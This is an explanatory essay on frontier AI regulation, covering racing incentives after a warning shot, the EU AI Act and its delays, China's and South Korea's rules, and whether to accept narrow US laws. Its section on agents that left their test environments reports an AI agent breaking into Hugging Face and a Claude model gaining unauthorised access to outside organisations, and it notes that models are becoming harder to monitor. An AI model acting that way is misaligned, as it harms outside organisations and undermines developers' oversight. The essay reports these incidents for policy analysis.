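### Would a warning slow the race by itself?

Game theory gives a reason to doubt some people's hope that a warning shot (a frightening but survivable incident) would persuade developers to slow down even without a law. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and found that knowing more about one another's progress can make the outcome more dangerous. A simpler model isolates the effect of a warning.

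Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or pause. Leading the field is worth 100 points, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, that developer gets all 100. Each developer that races adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, in which both would lose 1,000 points. If both race, each can expect to gain 50 points from the prize and lose 20 from the risk, for a net gain of 30. After a warning shot, both become convinced that each racer adds 3 percentage points instead of 1.

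| One developer's choice | Expected points if the rival races | Expected points if the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Race, before the warning | 30 | 90 |
| Pause, before the warning | −10 | 50 |
| Race, after the warning | −10 | 70 |
| Pause, after the warning | −30 | 50 |

After the warning, racing is still better by 20 points whatever the rival does, so both race and each expects to lose 10 points. If both had paused, each would have expected to gain 50. Both now know they are in more danger, but neither has a reason to stop alone. In general, racing is the better choice as long as half the prize exceeds the extra loss a developer expects from its own decision to race. Here that remains true until each racer adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

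The warning does make a law easier to design, because after it a guaranteed penalty for racing has to exceed only 20 points, rather than 40, to make pausing the better choice. Both developers would also prefer a rule that bound them both, which is consistent with rival executives supporting the same call for a slowdown while their companies kept competing. Anthropic, for example, released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

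Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. One is that developers choose only once. Real companies watch one another for years, and each could agree to pause only while the others did. They would need a way to detect cheating, and in the United States the agreement might break antitrust law. The Schiff and Banks amendment therefore has some importance if it would let companies cooperate on safety.

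In the model, a warning changes only the estimate of risk, but a real incident can also reduce the prize by scaring away customers, prompting staff to resign or leading to an order like the one of June 12. If the prize fell from 100 points to 50 after the warning, pausing would become the better choice even without a new law. But a developer might instead blame the incident on a careless rival and conclude that its own victory in the race would make the world safer.

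The FRONTIER Act would do little to change these incentives outside an emergency. It would punish a developer for missing reports or defying an emergency order, but not for racing when no catastrophe was imminent. Amodei's waiting period comes closer to the rule the two developers need, because it would slow them both before an emergency. But it would not directly bind a developer in another country, so an American company that expected a foreign rival to catch up in those 60 to 90 days would have good reason to oppose it.

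## How have the EU's single AI act and China's separate rules worked?

The European Union and China began writing binding AI rules at about the same time and chose opposite methods. The EU spent more than three years on one statute for almost every kind of AI, while China's internet regulator issued a short set of rules for each technology as it spread. Each method has been in use long enough to show some of its faults, though the two cases don't make a controlled experiment.

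### Two systems in one statute

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate how people used AI. The proposal would have banned a few practices, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, required some systems to be identified as AI, and left most others alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for these models, while France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

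The EU act's rules for models and its rules for high-risk uses now apply side by side. Suppose a German firm uses an American company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The American company has duties as the model's provider, however the model is used, and the German firm has duties because hiring is a high-risk use.

The new chapter is heaviest for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate less heavily trained models, and it can change the threshold itself unless the Parliament or the national governments object. This gives the EU a better defence against policy drift than the American statutes have. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model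 to:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the act's requirements. Signatories must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, and must usually bring in independent evaluators, which the act does not require. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must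 satisfy the Commission in some other way.

CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. For example, the American definitions probably didn't cover the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. The EU's rules also cover violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection, so a similar breach of an Irish health portal could well have counted.

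### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The act's parts take effect at different times, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, without enforcement |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, and most transparency rules apply |
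| December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delays. Its preamble attributes them to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The AI Act had set broad requirements for companies and left standards bodies to explain how to meet them, but the explanations weren't ready. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started.

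The amendment also narrowed the AI Act slightly. The act was meant to cover every sector, but it had begun to duplicate rules that some sectors already had. The amendment moved AI in machinery out of the act's main rules and ordered the Commission to write equivalent requirements under the machinery law by August 2028. For some other products, the Commission may switch off duties under the act where an older product law protects people equally well.

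None of this delayed enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while legislators were still negotiating the amendment. The part of the act that matters most for catastrophic risk therefore started on time, while the part on hiring tools was delayed by 16 months. If a broad law's chapters have separate start dates and enforcers, some can succeed while others fail.

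### The powers since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million, 200 times the maximum in New York for a single violation.

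The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists, among the risks developers must address, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. It also announces a secure channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the enforcers.

The AI Office, which holds these powers, is small. It had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. With so few people, the office must rely heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November a group of organisations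 and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### The agents that left their test environments

The AI Act's first hard case, which began before the Commission could impose fines, involved two similar incidents. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

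The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

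The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Officials didn't need a new statute to ask about a newly noticed danger, which is an advantage of a broad duty to assess risk.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So five months after the Hugging Face break-in, it had neither fined a company nor found any company in breach.

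### The research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover these incidents, because both happened during testing. The text reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) gives this argument considerable support. The act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. According to Recital 25, legislators wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

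The Commission has several possible answers. If a model was already on sale when it escaped, the exclusion for work before release no longer protects its developer. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. For example, a developer might test a model in March, see it break into another company's servers, and release it in June. The act may not have applied in March, but it would from June, and the Commission could then ask why the developer's risk assessment had not dealt with a danger the developer had already seen. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

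Another answer, weaker than the one about the June release, is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company has reached the real world. The act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer whose agent escaped from a simulation hadn't planned a trial of that kind.

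The Commission would have a much harder case under the EU's AI act if the developer never released the model. The act's preamble also suggests that the duties don't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California's much narrower SB 53 does cover internal use, at least by requiring regular risk summaries. The EU's comprehensive act may therefore cover less than SB 53 does on the dangers of internal use, which are among the most important.

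The gap exists because the AI Act is built like European product safety law, in which most duties begin when a company puts something on the market. That suits a lift or a toy, which can't hurt the public while it is still in the factory, but a frontier model can attack other people's computers from inside the laboratory. Because duties on testing, incident reporting and security all depend on the same starting point, a single exclusion can remove all of them. European laws on hacking and data protection still apply to an escaped agent, so even here the EU has a patchwork of other laws.

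### China's rules, one technology at a time

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote its main AI rules with other ministries, without a new statute for each one. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023) describes how officials built up tools and expertise with each rule.

| Subject | In force | What the rules added | What they reused |
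|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | A registry of algorithms, and a right to switch off personal recommendations | Security assessments from 2018 rules on services that can sway public opinion |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Labels on realistic synthetic content, identity checks on users | Registry, security assessments |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Duties on training data and on what a model produces | Registry, security assessments, labels |
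| Labelling | September 2025 | Hidden labels inside files, checks by platforms | Labels from 2023, with details due at registration |

Chinese officials created the registry for the algorithms that choose what people see on news and video apps. A company whose service could influence public opinion had to file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. When officials turned to synthetic media, they told those companies to use the same registry. The generative AI rules refer back to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for registration and to the synthetic media rules for labels.

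China's piecemeal approach coped well with unexpected events, through the kind of incremental adjustment Lindblom described. Officials approved the synthetic media rules on November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release made them look incomplete. The following April, they published a draft on generative AI that required output to be "true and accurate". Companies objected that no developer could guarantee this, and the final version, issued in July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

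Under the rules, a company must in practice also get a public chatbot through registration before launch, which gives officials a power that American law lacks. The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. But the tests were mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. The standard also instructs developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no comparable tests for those dangers, so registration barely checked for catastrophic risk.

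The generative AI rules also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory before release would probably fall outside them, much as it might fall outside the EU's act. The gap depends on when the duties begin, so legislators can make this mistake in one long statute or several short rules.

### The general law that China postponed

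China considered a comprehensive law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and academics published model drafts. The 2025 plan left it out and mentioned only advancing legislation for AI's healthy development. Legislators instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, which supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the narrow rules caused the delay. Those rules had dealt with the most urgent political concerns, but officials also worried about slowing Chinese companies in their competition with American ones.

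On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". This could mean a general law or more separate rules. The standards might close the gap in regulation before release if officials make them binding and apply them to models that companies don't release.

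### South Korea's framework act

South Korea shows that a broad law can also be mild. Its legislature merged 19 bills into a framework act on AI, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 22, 2026. The act supports industry, sets duties for "high-impact" uses and requires labels for AI-generated content. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It is too early to judge the act's effect.

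### How much depends on the political system

China regulated much faster than the EU. Its generative AI rules took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply after 32 months, and the Commission could enforce them after 44. Part of that time went into covering more risks, since the EU's chapter on these models deals directly with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

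The EU's act proved easier to revise than critics of large statutes might expect. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in under eight months, adding new bans as well as delays. Lawmakers moved quickly partly because companies would have faced rules without standards if the deadline had been missed. Easy revision also carries a risk, because an industry that wanted to weaken a duty could benefit from the same urgency.

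Congress could not simply copy either method. A Chinese agency can issue a new rule without persuading an opposition party or a separately elected legislature, so officials can easily regulate in small steps. In Congress, each small step would again have to get past everyone who can block a bill. The nearest American equivalent would be an agency with broad rulemaking power. Congress would first have to create that agency, and companies could challenge its rules in court. Developers in China have no comparable recourse, and because rules were easy to add, officials could also easily use them for censorship.

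The EU's system is closer to the American one but has fewer points at which a minority can block a law. The Commission alone proposes most legislation, so legislators had one text to amend instead of several rival bills. The act needed the support of at least 55 per cent of national governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single country could veto it. Preemption was also easier to settle, because the EU's legal authority for the act rests largely on preventing differences between national rules. Member states gave up much of their freedom to regulate AI differently, although they may still protect workers more strictly.

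Most companies affected by the EU's frontier rules are American. This made it easier for the EU to pass strict rules, but enforcing them may be harder as a result. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law. An American regulator would face stronger domestic lobbying but would not risk a trade dispute each time it fined a Californian developer.

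## Should those worried about catastrophe accept narrow laws now or hold out for a broad one?

Legislators and campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe often have to decide whether to support a modest bill or oppose it in the hope of a better one. In the United States in 2024 and 2025, the choice was mostly between a state law and a federal law that nobody had written. By late 2026, they also had to choose between a limited federal bill and a broader one.

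### Salib's case for the bill on offer

The law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, noticed that several writers wanted targeted rules against AI disasters but opposed the targeted bills that legislators proposed. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not yet signed it. That version would have required developers spending at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against unreasonable risks of disaster. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

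Salib mainly argued that most objections to the bill would apply to any law. All statutes contain some vague words, all regulators have limited staff, and any fixed fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Critics who raise these problems should therefore describe a better law and give some reason to expect Congress to offer it. In Salib's view, they had done little of either. The drafters had also dealt with much of what critics disliked. The spending threshold left out nearly all start-ups, developers could choose their own precautions, and private parties couldn't sue. Salib made this argument despite being sceptical of AI regulation in general.

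But almost any weak law is "better than nothing," so Salib's argument could become as general as the objections it answers. It justifies supporting a bill only if the bill reduces the risk and doesn't do much to prevent a better one.

### The case for one federal standard

Salib was replying partly to Kevin Frazier. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), Frazier predicted that New York's attorney general would lack the staff to take on the largest developers and might pursue the smallest instead. He also predicted that state judges with little training in AI would be the first to decide which precautions were "reasonable", and that later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. He doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. He thought developers might respond to the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models by writing ever longer test reports, which he called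 "accountability theatre".

A year earlier, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, had objected to California's SB 1047 on more basic grounds. The bill's rules on training models would affect all Americans, most of whom can't vote in California. State legislators also lack the classified intelligence they would need to weigh safety against competition with other countries. Ball and Rozenshtein thought it would be risky for Congress to wait until state laws became burdensome before overriding them. Companies plan AI investments years ahead, so even a few years under bad rules might do lasting damage.

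These arguments give someone worried about catastrophe less reason to hold out than they first appear to. Ball and Rozenshtein accepted that SB 1047 would be a good bet for anyone convinced that the near-term risk was substantial enough to justify slower progress. They objected to one state settling that question for the country. They also suggested that Congress might have deliberately chosen not to regulate models. If so, anyone who opposed a state law in favour of a federal one was in practice choosing no law.

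Frazier's doubts about enforcement matter more, because a law that officials can't enforce removes little risk. These doubts are a reason to expect less from a state law, but they count against supporting it only if it has a serious downside.

### Which of Salib's premises still hold

In June 2025 no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so Salib could say that the first one would not conflict with any other. Three states now have one, so that premise is out of date. But Salib's suggestion that later states could copy the first has held up well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's act "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork.

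Salib also wrote that there would be no federal action on AI safety "anytime soon". Congress has still not passed an AI safety law, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. But the rest of the premise is out of date, because the administration has used export controls against a frontier model and members of both parties have written bills with emergency powers. Critics of a narrow law can now point to a stronger federal bill, which they could not do when Salib wrote.

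The bill Salib defended also became weaker before it took its final form. New York's act now sets no minimum level of safety, makes audits optional and caps fines at a tenth of the earlier amounts. Supporters who accept the bill on offer may still end up with a weaker one, because opponents can keep bargaining after the legislature votes.

The position of Ball, a critic of SB 1047, also shifted. In autumn 2025, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* set out Ball's proposal for a federal law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risks. Ball based it on SB 53, California's narrow law, which many large companies had ended up supporting. In return, states could not pass new AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years.

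### How a narrow law could backfire

A narrow law could also create a false sense of safety. A developer that publishes a framework and passes a compliance audit can truthfully say it obeys the safety law, but neither step shows that its models are safe. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. A voter who hears only that California regulates frontier AI probably won't know this.

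Experiments on climate policy suggest that a small remedy can reduce support for a large one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The mild measure seemed to offer hope of an easy fix. Disclosing how little it would achieve helped remove the effect. Legislators face pressures that experiments don't reproduce, but supporters of a narrow AI law can easily take the same precaution by saying what it doesn't cover.

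A narrow law can also use up political will. Legislators who have voted for an AI safety law can tell voters that they acted, and committee chairs may turn to other subjects. Companies that have paid to comply and auditors whose business depends on the existing rules may then resist new ones.

But opponents also organise when there is no law. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York that year and had spent more than $100,000 on advertisements against the RAISE Act and other bills. Hester and Marcus, a Maryland state senator and a retired psychology professor, argue that a lack of oversight would itself invite more lobbying to keep accountability weak.

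Badly designed laws are probably the most likely to provoke a backlash. Charlie Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism* that Colorado's AI Act, which critics considered burdensome, built considerable support for broad federal preemption before it took effect.

So far, the frontier safety laws seem to have been steps toward further legislation. Illinois used California's SB 53 as a template and added audits. Bullock found in 2026 that the draft Great American AI Act copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states then signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause. The draft's sponsors went on to produce the narrower FRONTIER Act. Bullock, who had judged the draft harmful as written, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever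 introduced".

This is good evidence that narrow state laws influenced what members of Congress proposed, but not that those laws made Congress more likely to pass the proposals. State privacy laws both helped and hindered efforts to pass a federal one. No comparable example exists of a narrow federal law on frontier AI. Such a law might relieve more of the pressure on Congress than a state law does.

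### A break-even calculation

Whether to accept a narrow law depends on how much risk it removes and how much it delays a broad one. A simple model can compare these two effects. All the numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a broad law would halve the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe (b = 0.5) and a narrow law would cut it by a tenth (a = 0.1). A broad law would replace the narrow one. The period is the next five years (T = 5).

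If legislators reject the narrow law, Congress has a 30 per cent chance each year of passing a broad law that takes effect the following year, so p = 0.3. The country is certain to lack a broad law in year 1. The chance that it still lacks one is 70 per cent in year 2, 49 per cent in year 3, about 34 per cent in year 4 and about 24 per cent in year 5. Adding these chances gives the expected number of years without a broad law: 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24, or about 2.77. For any yearly chance x, the same sum is:

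L(x) = (1 − (1 − x)^T) / x

The next step is to count risk in units of one year with neither law. If a broad law were in force throughout, the five years would carry 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units. Each year without it adds another 0.5 units, or only 0.4 if the narrow law is in force. Holding out therefore carries an expected 2.5 + 0.5 × 2.77, or about 3.89 units. Accepting the narrow law carries 2.5 + 0.4 × L(q), where q is the yearly chance of a broad law once the narrow one exists. The 2.5 appears on both sides and cancels, so the narrow law is worth taking if:

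(b − a) × L(q) < b × L(p)

With these numbers, L(q) must be below about 3.47 years, so q must be above about 0.18. The narrow law is therefore worth accepting unless it lowers the yearly chance of a broad law from 30 per cent to below about 18 per cent.

If the narrow law has no effect on that chance, the total falls from 3.89 units to 3.61. If it raises the chance to 40 per cent, the total falls to 3.42. If it lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the total rises to 4.14, so holding out would have been better.

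The next table gives the break-even chance for other periods and other narrow laws. As before, the broad law halves the risk and has a 30 per cent chance of passing each year if legislators reject the narrow one.

| Period that matters | Narrow law cuts risk by 5% | By 10% | By 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 9% | Always worth taking |
| 5 years | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| 10 years | 27% | 23% | 15% |

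Someone who expects the main danger within three years should accept a narrow law more readily than someone planning for ten, because a broad law has less time to pass and do any good. A very weak law is worth accepting only if it barely affects the prospects of a broad one.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every year is equally dangerous. If the risk doubled each year instead, most of it would fall late in the period, when a broad law would be more likely to exist. The break-even chance over five years would rise from about 18 to about 24 per cent, so people who expect rapidly growing danger have more reason to worry about delay.

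It also assumes that the broad law would be equally good whether or not a narrow one came first. Incident reports collected under a narrow law might help Congress write a better broad one. If that law cut the risk by 60 per cent instead of 50, the break-even chance would fall to about 14 per cent. A narrow law could also make the broad one worse, if Congress copied its mistakes.

A federal law meant to reduce risk can increase it by preempting state laws. Suppose a federal bill removed less risk than the state laws it displaced, leaving the yearly risk 2 per cent higher. In the formula, a would be −0.02, and the bill would be worth accepting only if it raised the yearly chance of a broad law above about 32 per cent. Bullock raised this kind of objection to the draft Great American AI Act. The draft's federal rules were better than the existing state ones, but it would have blocked stronger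 laws that states might have passed from 2027 to 2029.

The least realistic assumption is that the chance of a broad law is the same every year. The chance rises and falls, so a narrow law passed in a quiet year may barely delay a broad one, while the same law passed at the height of an alarm could use up the best opportunity for years. Holding out therefore makes the most sense when a broad bill is ready and close to having the votes, though a bill that seems close can still fail, as the 2022 privacy bill did.

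### Building expertise before imposing rules

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) tries to keep the choice open by having the government build expertise quickly while postponing most restrictions. Developers would report on their models to federal officials, employees could safely warn about dangers, and the government's testing centre would get more money and a permanent legal basis. Winter and Bullock argue that hiring specialists and setting up secure ways to handle data takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will regulate badly.

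Companies would bear little of the cost. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

This course needs generous funding and salaries high enough to attract people from AI companies. A new administration could defeat it by leaving posts empty or ignoring the experts' advice. It could also fail if a dangerous model appears before officials have the legal authority to stop it, even if they can recognise the danger.

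### A short law with wide rulemaking power

Congress could also pass a short statute and let an agency write the details. Winter and Bullock give the example of California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. Correcting the threshold would have required another bill, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

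ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026, would give a regulator power to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle and could not lower the margin of safety. Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The blueprint would apply to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, so it would cover well-funded start-ups with nothing to sell, which the state laws mostly miss.

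Such a statute needs to grant power clearly, because courts may strike down rules that rest on a vague grant. It could also fail if the agency never wrote the rules, as happened with bankers' bonuses after 2010, so it would need strict defaults that apply until the agency does. ARI proposes that the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, which would let any single actor with the power to block renewal end the protection.

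### Emergency powers with limits

ARI would also let named senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The court would then rule quickly, and the order would stay in force until the ruling or until a fixed period ran out. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

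Officials would have three days to go to court, so they would need people who already knew the model well. Emergency powers therefore depend on the expertise that Winter and Bullock want to build. Yet they left a large expansion of emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use such powers to punish its opponents. They cited a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be misusing such powers against Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation.

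In August, after several AI agents had escaped from their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold, a colleague of Winter and Bullock at the Institute for Law & AI, called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident (LawAI (2026)). The two positions are compatible if a statute defines the powers narrowly, though even well-written powers are useless if the responsible official refuses to use them.

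### Bills and triggers prepared in advance

Advocates who can't pass a broad law now can still have one ready. This takes little money, but the drafters must keep the text up to date. Opponents of a broad law can also prepare bills. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* announced a draft federal bill, which Ball had helped write, to override state laws like SB 1047. Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* later put the offer of disclosure in exchange for preemption into statutory language. After an alarm, Congress could therefore turn to whichever draft had more support, and if the alarm were itself a catastrophe, even the best draft would come too late to prevent it.

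A law with a trigger avoids some of this delay, because Congress passes it now but its duties begin only when a stated condition is met. LawAI suggests using the cost of compliance as the condition. In its example, limits on exporting dangerous models would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that software could identify those models cheaply and accurately. The software would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and wrongly flag or miss no more than 1 per cent. Such a law would address both the fear that rules will come too early and the fear that they will never come.

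LawAI acknowledges that an unwilling Secretary could put off the finding indefinitely. The condition also measures danger only indirectly. LawAI expects that systems too weak to automate compliance will pose less risk, but a model might become good at designing pathogens before anyone built the compliance software. For catastrophic risk, a failed safety test or a serious incident would be a better trigger.

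### Matching preemption to federal duties

The dispute over state law has blocked so many bills that a compromise on it may matter more than any other. Bullock proposes that Congress displace state rules roughly one for one, so that a federal duty to report incidents would replace only state duties to report incidents. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI likewise said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax).

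ARI's version leaves state laws in force but lets a developer satisfy a state duty by meeting a federal one that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. If a state required incident reports within 72 hours and the federal law required the same reports within 48, one federal report would satisfy both. If the federal deadline were 15 days, the developer would still have to meet the state's 72-hour deadline. A state rule on shutting down models would still apply if no federal rule covered the subject.

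Someone would have to decide which duties were equivalent, and developers would probably take close cases to court. The larger obstacle is that states could still go further than Congress. Companies that want a single set of national rules would gain less from this arrangement than from a federal law that stopped states from doing so, and they might refuse to support strong federal duties in return.

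Preemption is the main thing supporters of safety rules can offer those companies. Bullock warned in 2025 that if Congress overrode state laws first and promised federal rules later, it would have less reason to write those rules. The order also matters within a single bill. Congress could avoid the gap in the FRONTIER Act by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.
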